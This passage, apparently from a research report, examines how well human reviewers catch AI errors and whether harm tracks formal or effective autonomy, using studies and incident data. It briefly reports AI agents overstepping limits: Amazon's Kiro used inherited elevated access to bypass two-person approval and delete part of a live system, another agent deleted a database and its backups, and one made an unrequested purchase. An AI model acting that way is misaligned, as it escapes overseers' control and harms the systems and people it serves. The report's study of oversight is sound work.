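Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this conflict is unavoidable for much of the work that police forces want general-purpose AI to do. An officer using a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, can use their knowledge of the situation to decide whether the score makes sense, without repeating the calculation. But a language model that summarises evidence or writes an assessment does the analysis the officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in it, the officer must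 either already know the right analysis, which makes the model redundant, or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save.

They conclude that it is incoherent to expect both the promised time savings and meaningful oversight. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have found out how it behaves in specific policing tasks.

The argument is conceptual, and it is too strong as a general rule. Even in the example above, a full check still saves 14 minutes. Many checks take far less time than the work itself. Finding a useful precedent can take a lawyer hours, but looking up a citation takes a minute or so. Someone at West Midlands Police could have exposed the invented West Ham match with one search, without redoing the rest of the report. If the check in the example took 5 minutes instead of 45, a full review would save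 54 minutes.

Relins and Birks's argument is stronger when the error is an omission. An officer with a one-page summary of a 300-page case file can compare each statement with the page it came from, but can only discover what the summary left out by reading the file. An easy check can also be less thorough than it looks. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who found that AI-written code that passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

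They also overstate the contrast between general systems and narrow tools. Detectives in Fargo had a facial recognition match, which is about as narrow as an output can be, and still sought charges against the wrong woman. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better than chance when they overruled a simple risk score. How much effort a check takes, and whether the reviewer knows something the system does not, seem to matter more than how general the system is.

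### Targets and blame

Employers can also reward agreement directly, as UnitedHealth did if it really required staff to stay within 1% of an algorithm's estimates. Pay can also make people avoid information that would help them check. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could ask why the AI considered one borrower riskier than another, and the answer might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying.

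Fear of blame can have a similar effect. A reviewer who overrules a correct output is solely responsible for the mistake, without the protection from blame that Albright thinks a recommendation gave Kentucky's judges.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about responsibility. In this experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair grade 8, and the others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had, then asked all of them for their own grade.

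| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the correction in the colleague group. When the grade was too high, the source made no significant difference. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

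The AI label was only part of the problem. Many teachers also stayed close to a wrong grade attributed to a colleague, even though they could work out the fair grade from the marks in front of them. They failed to correct overly generous grades more often than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly proposed them.

Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers how competent and responsible the grader seemed. Their analysis suggests that teachers let harsh AI grades stand partly because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. That would fit the idea that people check less when someone or something else seems responsible, but the evidence is weak. The teachers answered these questions after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. They also had no real student or parent to answer to.

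### Fading skills

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when the machines fail. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to check it. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) makes the same point about the EU's AI Act, which relies on competent overseers while AI takes over the work that keeps them competent.

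Doctors' results in colonoscopies without AI declined, which may be an example of fading skills. But skills probably fade too slowly to explain many of the failures. The physicians and radiologists in the experiments had learned to diagnose without AI, and most of them still let through many of its errors.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often add an explanation so that the reviewer can judge the advice. An explanation can expose a mistake, but it can also make it more convincing. In recent experiments, explanations often made people agree with the AI more but did not clearly help them catch more errors than a bare answer did.

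In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 entries to a health competition held by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Some screeners worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the entry, and others saw both the recommendation and a written rationale. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference, perhaps because screeners could look up the facts in the application.

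*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper from the same experiment, found that rationales did not improve the quality of decisions compared with bare recommendations. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version of the paper found that rationales led screeners to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether screeners with rationales still did better than those without AI.

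Explanations can mislead people and still improve their results overall. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, of which the AI classified ten correctly. When the AI gave only a prediction, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When the prediction came with an explanation written by a language model, the gain rose to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

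The explanation gave better results overall than the bare prediction because the AI was right so often. On these figures, it would do so whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A person whose melanoma the AI missed would still have been worse off with the explanation.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. But without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when the AI gave them only a prediction.

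The format of the explanation can matter a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
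|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept good advice. They rejected wrong advice more often than radiologists who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. This partly supports the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors recognise errors.

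GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). The advantage of that format remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did poorly because five named options can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth, although a list might be expected to encourage them to consider alternatives.

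Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to restore checking. The used-car buyers studied by Mishra and colleagues were right slightly more often when they were given explanations. But they overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) liked the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as much advice as before.

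*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points to a more serious problem. People who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it too much and made less use of what only they knew. Such knowledge probably let Allegheny County's call screeners resist wrong scores. An explanation is likely to be most useful if it directs the reviewer to separate evidence, such as a page in the patient's records.

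### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, so that the advice can't shape it and any disagreement is visible. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly varying whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after their first diagnosis. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

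Seeing the AI's answer first may have made participants more deferential. The researchers called participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher when the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw explanations from a language model, it was 19 points higher. The measure is crude, because each member of the public saw only two wrong predictions and could have misjudged both even without the AI's influence. The researchers still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

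Judging first has two drawbacks. A reviewer who has already decided may ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them early but hardly helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work unaided, which is a few seconds for a photograph of a mole but the full 60 minutes in the drafting example, where the AI would save no time.

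A less demanding option is to interrupt people only when something looks wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that steered people towards certain choices. People followed the steered recommendations 72% of the time without warnings and 54% with them. Versions that also forced people to stop and reflect did not significantly reduce compliance. None of the versions made people better at identifying manipulation themselves, so this protection depends on the warning system recognising the bad advice.

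### Planted errors, recorded reasons and sampled approvals

An employer can plant errors in ordinary work and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do this with X-ray scanners, whose software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. With planted errors, reviewers see mistakes more often, and the employer can estimate what share they catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 46% and 72%.

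At 45 minutes per check, those 50 cases would take 37.5 hours of reviewers' time. Someone also has to invent plausible errors and make sure that none takes effect, which is essential if the output is a message to a patient. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the employer will overestimate the catch rate. Making errors common may not be enough either, because physicians missed most of the errors in the simulation of replies to patients, where errors were common. Those physicians got no feedback between drafts, and feedback may matter more than how common the errors are.

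Employers can also require reviewers to give a written reason when they agree with the system. Poland's job centres required one only for overruling it. At one minute each, writing reasons for 10,000 decisions would take 167 hours. Reviewers could still paste in a stock sentence or let an AI write one. Requiring them to name a specific piece of evidence from the original file would make this harder, though not impossible.

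Sampling approvals means having a second person re-examine a random selection of the outputs that the first reviewer accepted. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 outputs, stop 50 wrong ones and approve the rest. A second person checks 200 of the approvals and finds nine errors, or 4.5%, which implies about 450 errors among all the approvals. The reviewers therefore caught about 50 of 500 errors, or 10%. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

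Rechecking the sample would take 150 hours at 45 minutes per approval, compared with almost 7,500 hours to recheck every approval. Reviewers may take more care if they know that someone could look at their work, but each approval has only a 2% chance of being selected. The second check can protect the people in the sample only if it happens before the output takes effect.

### Fewer, better-chosen reviews

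An organisation can also review fewer outputs and spend longer on each. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more information about the patient did. This was because the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight rather than too much, and treated them as independent of what they could already see. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a doctor or the AI, not both.

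Reviewers can catch more errors by checking a few cases thoroughly than by skimming all of them, but only if the cases are well chosen. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and reviewers have 900 minutes. If they spend nine minutes on every draft and catch, say, 20% of the errors, they stop two. They could instead fully check the 20 drafts that the system rates as least certain and catch 90% of the errors among them. If six of the wrong drafts are in that group, they stop five or six errors. But if the system's ratings are no better than chance, the group will include only about two wrong drafts, and reviewers will do slightly worse than if they had skimmed everything.

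The disadvantage falls on the people affected by the other 80 drafts, because no human checks the output before it takes effect. In the UK, the safeguards for solely automated decisions would apply to any significant decisions among them. The organisation would also need to check a few of the 80 at random, because reviewers would otherwise never see the errors that the system makes with high confidence.

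## Does the severity of harm follow formal autonomy?

The severity of AI failures does not seem to follow formal autonomy. Failures involving systems that only give advice range from invented citations that cost a lawyer $2,500 to a low risk score given seven weeks before a killing.

### The cases compared

| Advice | Who was meant to check | Evidence on the catch rate | Later checks | Can the harm be undone? | Worst documented harm |
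|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of court filings | The signing lawyer | Unknown, because nobody counts the errors lawyers remove | Opposing lawyer, judge, appeal | Mostly, but the time is lost | A refusal to protect a child, which stood for 17 months |
| Drafts of replies to patients | A physician | About 33% in a simulation | None before the patient reads the reply | Depends on the illness | None, because the patients were invented |
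| Software readings of electrocardiograms | A clinician | About 75% | Another clinician, if one looks again | Usually, unless a drug causes serious bleeding | Unnecessary blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs |
| Risk scores for women in Spain | A police officer | Unknown, but officers keep about 95% of levels | Judge, scheduled reassessment | Not after a serious attack | Death |
| Profiles of unemployed people in Poland | A job counsellor | Unknown, but counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles in early figures | A new assessment | Partly | Loss of regular job-centre services |
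| Facial recognition lead in Fargo | Detectives and prosecutors | Unknown, because nobody counts discarded matches | Defence lawyer | Not the time in jail | More than five months in custody |
| Pretrial scores in a mid-Atlantic city | A judge | Nearly 70% of judges overruled scores no better than chance | Not studied | Not time in jail or a new crime | About 15% more missed court dates and new arrests, because of overrides |
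| Child-welfare scores in Allegheny County | A call screener | Roughly 70% for high-risk families with scores that were too low | Another call to the hotline | Not after serious abuse | Probably some needless investigations |
| UnitedHealth's estimates of nursing stays | Coordinators and medical directors | Unknown | Appeals, which most patients don't use | Money can be repaid, but lost health may not return | Allegedly, bills of $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year |
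| Cigna's flagged claims | A company doctor | Probably close to zero | Appeal by the patient | Yes, if Cigna pays later | Unpaid medical bills, in unknown numbers |

The share of errors that reviewers caught does not predict how bad the worst outcome was. Clinicians checking electrocardiograms probably caught far more errors than Cigna's doctors did, but the errors the clinicians missed could be more dangerous. The harm from an uncaught error depends mainly on what the decision controls, such as a place on a course, a prescription or police protection.

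Severity also depends on whether anyone can correct the error before the harm becomes permanent. An opposing lawyer can expose an invented citation before the judge rules. Angela Lipps was already in jail when bank records cleared her, so they could only shorten her detention. Lobna Hemid was killed before her scheduled reassessment.

A single fault can also affect many people. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an English test that immigrants took to stay in the UK. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. ETS declared more than half of the flagged results invalid and the rest questionable. The government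 cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. An employee listening to one recording might reasonably have deferred to the software, but anyone who looked at the total should have doubted that almost everyone had cheated.

Hoffmann concludes from more than 200 incidents that the way organisations design, test, use and govern an AI system matters more for the risk of harm than the system's capabilities. The table fits that conclusion, since even Cigna's simple comparison of codes can leave patients with bills they shouldn't have to pay. But a system's capabilities don't determine how much autonomy it has, so the conclusion does not directly answer whether the severity of harm follows formal autonomy.

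The ten selected cases also can't establish whether the severity of harm follows formal autonomy. All ten systems were formally limited to giving advice, so formal autonomy can't explain why their outcomes differed. The cases show that severe harm does not require a formally autonomous system, but the table includes no such systems for comparison, so it can't show whether they cause worse harm on average.

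The worst documented harm is also a poor basis for ranking the cases. A system that handles more decisions has more chances to cause severe harm, and VioGén has handled far more than a simulation with 20 physicians. Courts and journalists choose which cases to document partly by how shocking they are. Bad advice also may not have caused the outcome that followed it. Hemid's husband might have killed her even if the police had given her a higher rating.

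### How incident databases record autonomy

A large collection of incidents could include both advisory and autonomous systems. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI. CSET annotated part of it by hand.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives totals for an early group of about 100 incidents. Annotators rated autonomy as high in 31 incidents, where no human was involved in carrying out the system's action; medium in 36, where the system made a decision and a human oversaw the resulting action; and low in 14, where the system only supported a decision that a human made and carried out. They separately rated the harm as negligible in 46 incidents, minor in 19, moderate in 12 and severe in 6. Most of the remaining incidents were unclear.

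The page does not break down severity by level of autonomy, so all or none of the six severe incidents could have involved low-autonomy systems. Someone could match the two ratings for each incident, but six severe cases spread over three levels of autonomy would be too few to show a pattern. The severity scale also treats near misses like actual harm, so an incident in which someone almost died can count as severe.

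CSET's next scheme numbers the levels in the opposite direction. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, Autonomy1 means the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. Autonomy2 means a human can observe the system and override its decisions in real time. Autonomy3 means the system gives information to a human "who actively chooses to proceed" with it. Annotators also recorded the number of deaths and injuries, but CSET left a general treatment of severity to future versions of its framework.

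The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page describes the autonomy field as measuring how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident. The definitions cover only what role the human had, not how well the human performed it, although the description suggests effective autonomy. A detective who spends a week investigating a lead and one who requests a warrant straight away would both count as Autonomy3. A doctor who signs a batch of denials probably would too, unless the annotator decided that signing them was not an active choice.

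CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents. By June 2026 the database held 1,505 incidents, so at most about a fifth had one of these autonomy labels.

The remaining records can be incomplete. For example, *Incident 747*, the AI Incident Database's record on VioGén, has no CSET autonomy label. An automated classifier listed "AI" as the main cause, although the police could have raised Hemid's rating. The record gives the incident date as 18 July 2024, more than two years after Hemid's death, and covers all 247 women killed after an assessment. Anyone counting incidents would count these deaths as one incident, or as two if they included a separate record about the same system.

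The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that classifies AI risks, has an *AI Incident Tracker* that uses a language model to rate severity across the whole database. It rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A separate national security view includes a classification of autonomy, but an incident's importance for national security differs from the harm to the people involved.

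These severity ratings are also hard to average. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses an export of the tracker's data, treats them as ordinal, meaning they rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are. A harm at level 4 is worse than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two incidents rated 1 and 5 would have the same average as two rated 3, even though the first pair might include a catastrophe.

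### What the published comparisons found

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to relating autonomy to harm. It collects 487 records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system had itself acted. The researchers recorded whether a real person or organisation had suffered harm, or whether someone had only demonstrated that harm was possible.

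The share of records with actual harm rose steeply with autonomy (second column). The other columns split the records by how the problem came to light, using sums of some of the paper's published counts. They exclude demonstrations by researchers.

| Autonomy during the event | Actual harm, all records | Actual harm, attacks and accidents | Actual harm, responsibly disclosed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
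| Assistant | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 57 |
| Needed approval for consequential actions | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 13 |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 74 |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 30 of 33 | 1 of 20 |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks and accidents caused harm, but almost none of the disclosed flaws did. The overall share of records involving harm is low for assistants mainly because most of their records are flaws that researchers reported before anyone was hurt. Kumar and colleagues therefore say their figures do not identify an effect of autonomy. The figures don't rule one out either, since only nine of the attacks and accidents involved the two least autonomous groups.

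The comparison also leaves out the 36 records most like rubber-stamping, in which a person had acted on an AI's output. Of these, 31 (86%) involved actual harm. This doesn't show that advice is more dangerous than action, because people rarely report bad advice that nobody followed. The registry also doesn't measure how severe the harm was, so a small unwanted purchase and the loss of a company's database would each count once.

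*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares types of failure instead. The researchers classified 695 incidents from two public collections, 453 with low autonomy and 242 with high autonomy, and identified 12 types of failure. All 12 occurred at both levels, but some were much more common at one level. High-autonomy systems accounted for 35% of all incidents, but for 90% (54 of 60) of those in which people saw a problem and had no real chance to stop it. They accounted for only 25% (38 of 152) of those in which nobody noticed an error before it affected someone or something else.

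This suggests that a person with more control over each step has more chances to intervene, but may still not notice a problem. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is in general use.

Both the low-autonomy and high-autonomy groups include trivial and fatal incidents. At low autonomy, Apple's software announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played, and a 14-year-old boy killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot. At high autonomy, an OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 although a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, and a Tesla driver died while relying on Autopilot. The boy's death would not have appeared in a table about reviewers, because his conversations with the chatbot were not advice for someone else to approve.

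### Why the data don't settle it

Incident databases, like the lists of invented citations and wrongful arrests, mostly leave out successful checks. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A successful check could qualify as a near harm, but a journalist would first have to hear about it.

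*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because so much AI harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But lower bounds don't allow a fair comparison between two groups of incidents if people report one more often than the other. Harm from AI advice could easily be missing more often than harm from agents. If a doctor follows a wrong AI suggestion, the hospital may record only the doctor's mistake, whereas the AI's role is obvious when an agent deletes a company's files.

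The labels are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues classed a system as high-autonomy if it took the lead and the user only approved its proposals. In CSET's later scheme, a similar arrangement could count as the least autonomous level, because a human chose to proceed. Wang and colleagues tried to record the role people actually had at the moment of failure, which is better than relying on the official procedure. But news reports seldom include how long a person looked at a proposal or what they checked.

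A formal check can even stop applying without anyone changing the policy. In December 2025, Amazon asked its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The company normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

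The most difficult problem is that organisations don't assign formal autonomy at random. They may let software send appointment reminders by itself but require a doctor to approve cancer diagnoses. Failures of the advisory system would then be more severe, even if the doctor's approval made every diagnosis safer. Conversely, a company may use autonomous agents for work that is too fast for people to check, and that speed may also make the work unusually dangerous.

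Autonomous vehicles show that high formal autonomy doesn't imply severe harm in most incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor. This doesn't mean these vehicles are safer than police risk scores, because the dataset can include a vehicle's minor bump, while a low risk score normally attracts attention only if something terrible follows.

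A fair comparison would apply different levels of review to similar cases of the same task. Researchers would have to count all the outputs, including the harmless ones, and measure the harm from the errors that took effect. Random assignment would be best where ethical. Wang and colleagues suggest testing agents in a similar way, keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the human's role.

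### A better system with a worse check

Even without such data, a hypothetical example shows how the harm from an advisory system can change while its formal autonomy stays the same. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a year and an employee reviews every one. At first, 10% of the outputs are wrong, and the employee catches 80% of the errors. A later version is wrong only 1% of the time, but the employee has come to trust it and catches only 10% of the errors.

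| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 800 | 10 |
| Errors that take effect | 200 | 90 |
| Share of errors that take effect | 20% | 90% |
| Errors that would take effect without a reviewer | 1,000 | 100 |

If the errors are equally harmful, total harm falls by 55%. The organisation is right to prefer the later version, unless it could keep the reviewer alert at a reasonable cost. But each error is now 4.5 times as likely to take effect. A person still approves every output, so the system's formal autonomy hasn't changed, but its effective autonomy has risen from low to nearly complete.

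An incident database would contain at most the 200 errors and then the 90, so its readers would probably conclude that oversight was working better. The organisation would have to sample the employee's approvals to discover the decline.

The improvement can also disappear if the organisation uses the system more. At the later error and catch rates, about 22,200 outputs produce 200 harmful errors. If the organisation processes 30,000 outputs because the system is better, 270 harmful errors take effect, which is more than with the first version.

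### A few errors that do most of the damage

Errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 95 would each cost $1 and five would each cost $1,000. Together they would cost $5,095. The same number of catches can be worth very different amounts:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the five costly errors | 5% | 98% |
| Stops five errors at random | 5% | 5% on average |
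| Stops only the 95 cheap errors | 95% | 2% |

Even the 5% average for random catches is misleading, because it comes from occasionally catching a costly error. About 77% of the time, five random catches would include none of the costly errors and would save only $5.

A reviewer who rarely overrules a system may therefore be far more valuable than one who corrects it all the time. A physician who fixes the greeting in every drafted reply but misses a child's ketoacidosis resembles the last reviewer in the table. Allegheny County's call screeners, who were better at recognising the more dangerous kind of error, came closer to the first.

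The example also reveals a weakness in a more formal approach. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as:

**expected loss = probability of failure × probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation × average severity of the harm**

If every error that takes effect causes harm, the middle term is one minus the catch rate after all checks. The formula improves on a simple count of errors by including severity, but Srivastava and Sah assume that average severity doesn't depend on the level of automation. In the example it does. The average error that takes effect costs about $51 if nobody reviews the outputs, but $1 if a reviewer stops the five costly ones.

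Srivastava and Sah's measure of automation comes closer to effective autonomy than a simple label does. It takes the highest of three scores for how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that needs human approval can therefore count as highly automated if people discover its failures too late. But people who can override a system may still not notice when they should. Srivastava and Sah leave it to future research to measure how much automation increases losses.

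### What happens when the reviewer is removed

A reviewer's value depends on how many errors the reviewer stops. In the example with equally harmful errors, removing the employee from the first version would raise the number of errors that take effect from 200 to 1,000. In the later version, it would raise the number from 90 to 100, or by about 11%. Both removals formally turn advice into autonomous action, but in the later version most of the practical change had already happened while the employee was still there.

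If many organisations remove reviewers who had almost stopped checking, more incidents will count as autonomous, but the harm from each error may hardly change. The average severity of autonomous incidents could even rise just because serious decisions, such as insurance denials, move into that group. If organisations instead keep a reviewer on paper for years while that person catches a smaller and smaller share of errors, the data would show no increase in autonomy.

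Removing reviewers who catch few errors can still be harmful, because those few catches may prevent most of the damage. If one of the ten errors the employee still catches would have killed someone, removing the employee does far more harm than the 11% increase in errors suggests. Before removing reviewers, an organisation should therefore find out which errors they catch.

Even a careless reviewer slows the system down. Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, but this still took them some time. Software acting alone could issue denials much faster, so a fault could affect many more people before anyone noticed.

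In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a software update reactivated old code that placed orders automatically. This was ordinary software rather than AI, but Srivastava and Sah use the case to show how quickly an automated failure can spread. If the losses came at a steady rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. In one incident that Wang and colleagues studied, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. Requiring approval before the deletion might have helped, but only if the approver understood what the agent was about to delete.

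A reviewer can also end a run of errors by catching just one. Suppose a fault would cause the same error 1,000 times if nobody intervened, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching it each time. If the reviewer stops the whole system after the first catch, about nine errors take effect on average. If the reviewer instead corrects each error they catch without reporting the fault, about 900 do.

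That calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of catching each error. But someone who doesn't recognise a fault the first time may not recognise it the hundredth time either. ETS's reviewers saw an implausibly high number of suspicious recordings and kept declaring results invalid. A person can stop a run of errors only if the organisation shows them the overall pattern and gives them the authority to shut the system down.
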